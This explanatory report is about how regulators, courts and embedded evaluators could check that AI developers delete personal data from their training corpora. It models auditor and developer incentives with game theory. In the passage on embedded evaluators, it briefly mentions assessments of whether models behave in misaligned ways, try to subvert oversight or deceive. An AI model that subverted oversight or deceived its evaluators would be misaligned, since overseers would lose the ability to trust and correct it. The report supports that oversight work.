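Marta cannot insist on any of this herself, but a data protection authority has enough legal power for every step of the audit. Article 58 of the GDPR lets an authority carry out audits, obtain access to all the personal data and information it needs for its work, and order a controller to provide information. The authority can also enter premises and examine equipment, following the procedures in national law. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

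Authorities seldom use that power on anything like this scale. Ireland's DPC made 13 site visits in 2025, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, at places such as restaurants, doctors' surgeries and solicitors' offices that had ignored people's requests or the complaint process. Fines are also rare. According to a figure cited in *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026), 1.3% of European investigations between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine.

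The DPC oversees AI developers mostly through supervision, which its September 2026 report on AI describes as "voluntary" and separate from formal inquiries. Companies present a product before launch, and officials review it and suggest changes. The Data Protection Commission (2026) says it dealt with about 180 AI products and services this way between 2021 and 2025, from companies including Apple, DeepSeek, Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X. It assessed thousands of pages of briefings, risk assessments and compliance documents. Most of these engagements ended in recommendations, though the DPC says it is ready to intervene urgently if a company does not reduce the risks enough.

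A deputy commissioner at Ireland's DPC told Linkomies that AI accounts for a quarter of the regulator's dealings with controllers, and that generative AI makes up 79% of that quarter (*Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*).

Supervision before launch has a clear advantage over an audit, because changes made before training can keep data out of a model, while an audit finds the data only after training. But officials who review a company's plan cannot see what it later trains on. Several companies promised in December 2026 not to train on private communications. To check that promise, the Data Protection Commission would need to examine finished corpora or training records, not just documents about a product.

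### Public summaries of training data

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and developers of older models have until August 2027. In the European Commission's template, developers name the large public datasets they used, state whether they licensed data or used their customers' data, list their crawlers and when they collected text, and describe the measures they took to respect copyright opt-outs.

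For scraped text, a developer has to list only the top 10% of domains by volume, or fewer if it is a small company. The former client's blog would almost certainly not be listed. The template also accepts very broad ranges for the amount of text. One runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, which is too wide for an auditor to use to check a declared corpus.

Marta can't learn from the summary whether a particular post was in the data, but she should be able to learn that the network trained on its members' posts. An auditor can compare the summary with the internal manifest and should ask about any dataset that appears in only one of them. The Commission can request further documents from developers and evaluate their models. Under the Act's introductory text, however, its AI Office should not check training data work by work for copyright compliance. Ireland's regulator also has some duties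 under the Act, but the law that will give it supervision and enforcement powers is still pending, according to the Data Protection Commission's *What is the DPC's role to regulate Artificial Intelligence?*.

California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. The summary must cover the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, the dates of collection, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether the datasets include personal information. Almost any large web corpus does include personal information, so that disclosure would not tell Marta whether her own data was used. The law does not require developers to disclose how many people opted out or what they did in response, and it sets no penalty of its own.

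### Inspection through the courts

Lawyers in copyright suits have seen more of some developers' training data than regulators are known to have seen. In September 2024, authors suing OpenAI agreed to terms for inspecting its data in a secure room at its San Francisco office, on a computer with no internet connection. In a separate suit, OpenAI gave The New York Times and the Daily News two virtual machines for searching its data. Their lawyers told the court in November 2024 that they had spent over 150 hours searching when OpenAI engineers erased the results stored on one machine. OpenAI recovered much of the data but not the folder structure and file names, and the lawyers said that without these they could not use it to show where the articles had been used. OpenAI disputed their account. To guard against such a loss, an auditor should keep a separate copy of the results.

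Litigation can also expose data that a developer never announced. In a suit by authors against Anthropic, evidence showed that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, as a judge described in a June 2025 ruling. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion.

Court inspection suits a newspaper with thousands of articles and a legal budget better than a translator with one post. The lawyers look only for their own clients' works, they may spend months negotiating search terms, and confidentiality orders usually keep the details private. The technical arrangements would still work for a privacy audit. The data stays on the developer's premises, the inspectors query it there, and only the agreed results leave.

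### Evaluators inside AI companies

Two leading developers have recently given outsiders internal access voluntarily. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced employee-like access for METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI models. Six METR employees have desks, company equipment and about the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what falls into them.

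OpenAI followed on 16 November with a pilot involving four assessors. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets rules for a secure on-site workplace, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that.

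| Evaluator | Where | What it examines | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks from its models, and how far AI speeds up its research | Training information is among the things Anthropic shares with evaluators instead of publishing |
| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of the model's attempts at tasks in that run |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert oversight | "Relevant" training data |
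| Transluce | OpenAI | How well internal tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Not a subject of the assessment |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Not a subject of the assessment |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that include training data among the resources assessors may see, depending on what each assessment needs. But all the assessments concern the models' behaviour and the safeguards around it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions for a team of six to answer in four months, all about subversion. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on the company's alignment tests. None of these projects is meant to check whether a developer trained on text that somebody had asked it to leave out.

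An auditor who can read the training data to see whether it rewards deception could use the same access to search for Marta's post, so the main obstacle is the scope of the agreements. Some of the publication rules would also suit a privacy audit. Apollo Research may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. A privacy auditor told that "the February export was never used" should likewise want either a signed statement or independent evidence.

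A weakness of voluntary access is that a company can end or narrow it. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could help, covering who pays the evaluators, what they may see and how they stay independent.

### A model of the auditor and the developer

An authority with a limited budget has to decide how often to inspect. Lin and colleagues study this question with game theory, which analyses choices that depend on what others will choose. In their game, an AI developer that has received deletion requests uses approximate unlearning and decides how thorough to be. An auditor decides how many inspections of the developer's model to carry out.

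The developer's choice is a number, ε. At zero, the model is statistically the same as one retrained without the data, apart from a tiny allowance for failure. Larger values permit a larger difference, and an infinite value means that the developer ignored the requests. Thorough deletion damages the model more, and the damage increases with η, the share of the training data that people want deleted:

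```
loss in quality = G × η² / ε
```

G is a constant that depends on the model. The auditor runs *m* separate tests and treats a single failed test as proof of non-compliance. In the simplest version, the chance of catching the developer is:

```
1 − e^(−m × ε)
```

A developer that is caught pays a fine and has to delete the data properly. The auditor gains from fines and from thorough deletion, and pays for each inspection.

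Suppose the fine is 20 times the cost of an inspection. The formula for the auditor's best reply gives these results:

| Developer's choice of ε | Best number of inspections | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 50% |
| 0.14 | 7.4 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 90% |
| 1 | 3.0 | 95% |

The fractions are averages, since an auditor can vary the number from case to case. The auditor does the most work when deletion is neither nearly perfect nor very poor. If it is nearly perfect, inspections cost more than they bring in, and if it is very poor, a few inspections are enough to expose it.

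Lin and colleagues prove that the game has exactly one equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither player would want to change alone. As people ask for more data to be deleted, the developer deletes less thoroughly to protect its model. With high fines and many requests, the auditor can then inspect less and still catch more violations. Lin and colleagues call this the "unlearning audit paradox".

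A regulator should be slow to act on this result. In the simulation with a fine of 20, the best number of inspections begins to fall only when people want more than 4.5% of the training data deleted, which would be 135 million documents in a corpus of three billion. The threshold would differ for another model, but developers of language models have reported nowhere near that many individual requests. Below the threshold, under the same theory, the best number of inspections rises as requests increase.

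Lin and colleagues also find that announcing the number of inspections in advance improves the auditor's combined score for money and compliance, by up to 2,549% compared with a simpler method of planning audits. An auditor that cares enough about revenue announces fewer inspections than it would have carried out in secret, and the developer deletes less thoroughly. In that case, Marta would be worse off even though the auditor's score improved.

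The results rest on several assumptions:

- The tests are independent of each other. At ε = 0.1, one test has a 9.5% chance of catching the developer and seven independent tests have a 50% chance. If all seven make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 9.5%. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that tests on the same model may well be correlated.
- Each test is as powerful as the theory allows. The statistical tests now available for language models are far from that.
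- One failed test is enough for a fine. If each test had a 5% false-alarm rate, seven independent tests would condemn an honest developer 30% of the time.
- The auditor knows how much deletion harms the model and what share of the data people want deleted.
- The fine is fixed, and the auditor counts it as a benefit.

The experiments used a handwritten-digit classifier with 7,850 weights and 1,000 training examples. Lin and colleagues also note that some EU countries have increased audits, while China, with steeper fines and probably more requests, has told companies to audit less often. This comparison is weak support for the theory because the two jurisdictions differ in so many other ways.

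The model is still useful for thinking about incentives. In the model, a developer that expects no inspections has no reason to delete anything, and any positive number of inspections gives it one. Each further inspection or increase in the fine has a smaller effect. This favours auditing many developers lightly over auditing one exhaustively, and an authority that makes 13 site visits a year could make many more before additional visits were wasted.

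### Trade secrets

Developers object that the choice and proportions of training data are among their most valuable secrets. This concern is real and already limits what outsiders may publish. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because competitors could use the confidential details to speed up their own work.

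Developers can protect their secrets by restricting what an auditor publishes, so secrecy is a poor reason to refuse access. The GDPR already binds the staff of data protection authorities to professional secrecy, and lawyers in the copyright suits have examined training data under similar restrictions. Privacy auditors also need to publish less than METR did. A finding such as "Three failures in 300 requests, all caused by one export program" would inform the public without helping a competitor. The list of fingerprints should stay on the developer's premises, since anyone who had it could hash a document and check whether it was in the corpus. Auditors should also insist on the same right METR has to disclose that a company required redactions and whether they affected important findings.

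Some companies made a related argument to Irish officials, saying they hadn't told the public about AI that detects fraud because criminals might learn to evade it. Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, quotes the regulator's answer that explaining the processing afterwards does not replace the duty to inform people beforehand. Transparency came up in 72% of the regulator's supervision decisions.

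### Cost

Evaluating advanced AI can be very expensive. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this work. Anthropic also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see, and no settled way to pay for them.

Most of that money is for testing models and safeguards, which requires scarce specialists. Tracing deletion requests is closer to ordinary auditing. If each of 300 sampled requests takes two hours to trace at $150 an hour, the work costs $90,000, which is under 1% of the cost of a $10 million training run. Building a manifest and keeping the logs will often cost more than the audit, but a developer needs most of these records anyway to honour the requests.

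The objection has more force for small developers, because they need about as large a sample as big ones unless they have very few requests. An authority could sample 59 requests from a small firm instead of 299, but it could then conclude only that fewer than 5% failed. It could also examine a widely used dataset once and let every developer who trains on an unchanged copy rely on the result.

### Records about people who asked to be forgotten

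An auditor needs records of deletion requests, but those records are themselves personal data. A list of everyone who asked an AI company to erase data would interest blackmailers, journalists and former clients. Keeping that list for years to verify the deletions seems to defeat their purpose.

Preserving evidence can conflict directly with deleting data. In May 2025, the judge handling discovery in The New York Times' suit ordered OpenAI to keep output data that it would otherwise have deleted, including ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted. The duty to keep new data lasted until late September. During those months, users who deleted a chat had reason to think it was gone, but OpenAI was storing it for a lawsuit they were not part of.

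It is best to keep much less than the full request. The permanent log can consist of a request number, dates, the action taken, a keyed hash of the person's identifier, and the fingerprints and MinHash values of the deleted text. An auditor can use the fingerprints and MinHash values to search a later corpus for exact and near copies without having the text. A person who has their request number can still find their entry. The company can store the letter and the name separately and delete them on a fixed date, such as the end of the next audit. The auditor would draw the sample from request numbers and see the names of only about 300 of the 12,000 people.

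This still leaves some risk. Anyone who obtained the MinHash values and guessed a text could confirm the guess, and somebody must keep Marta's name to search for copies that mention her only by name. She may prefer that the company keep no record of her, even if it can then no longer recognise the next copy of her former client's story. The company should explain this choice when she makes her request.
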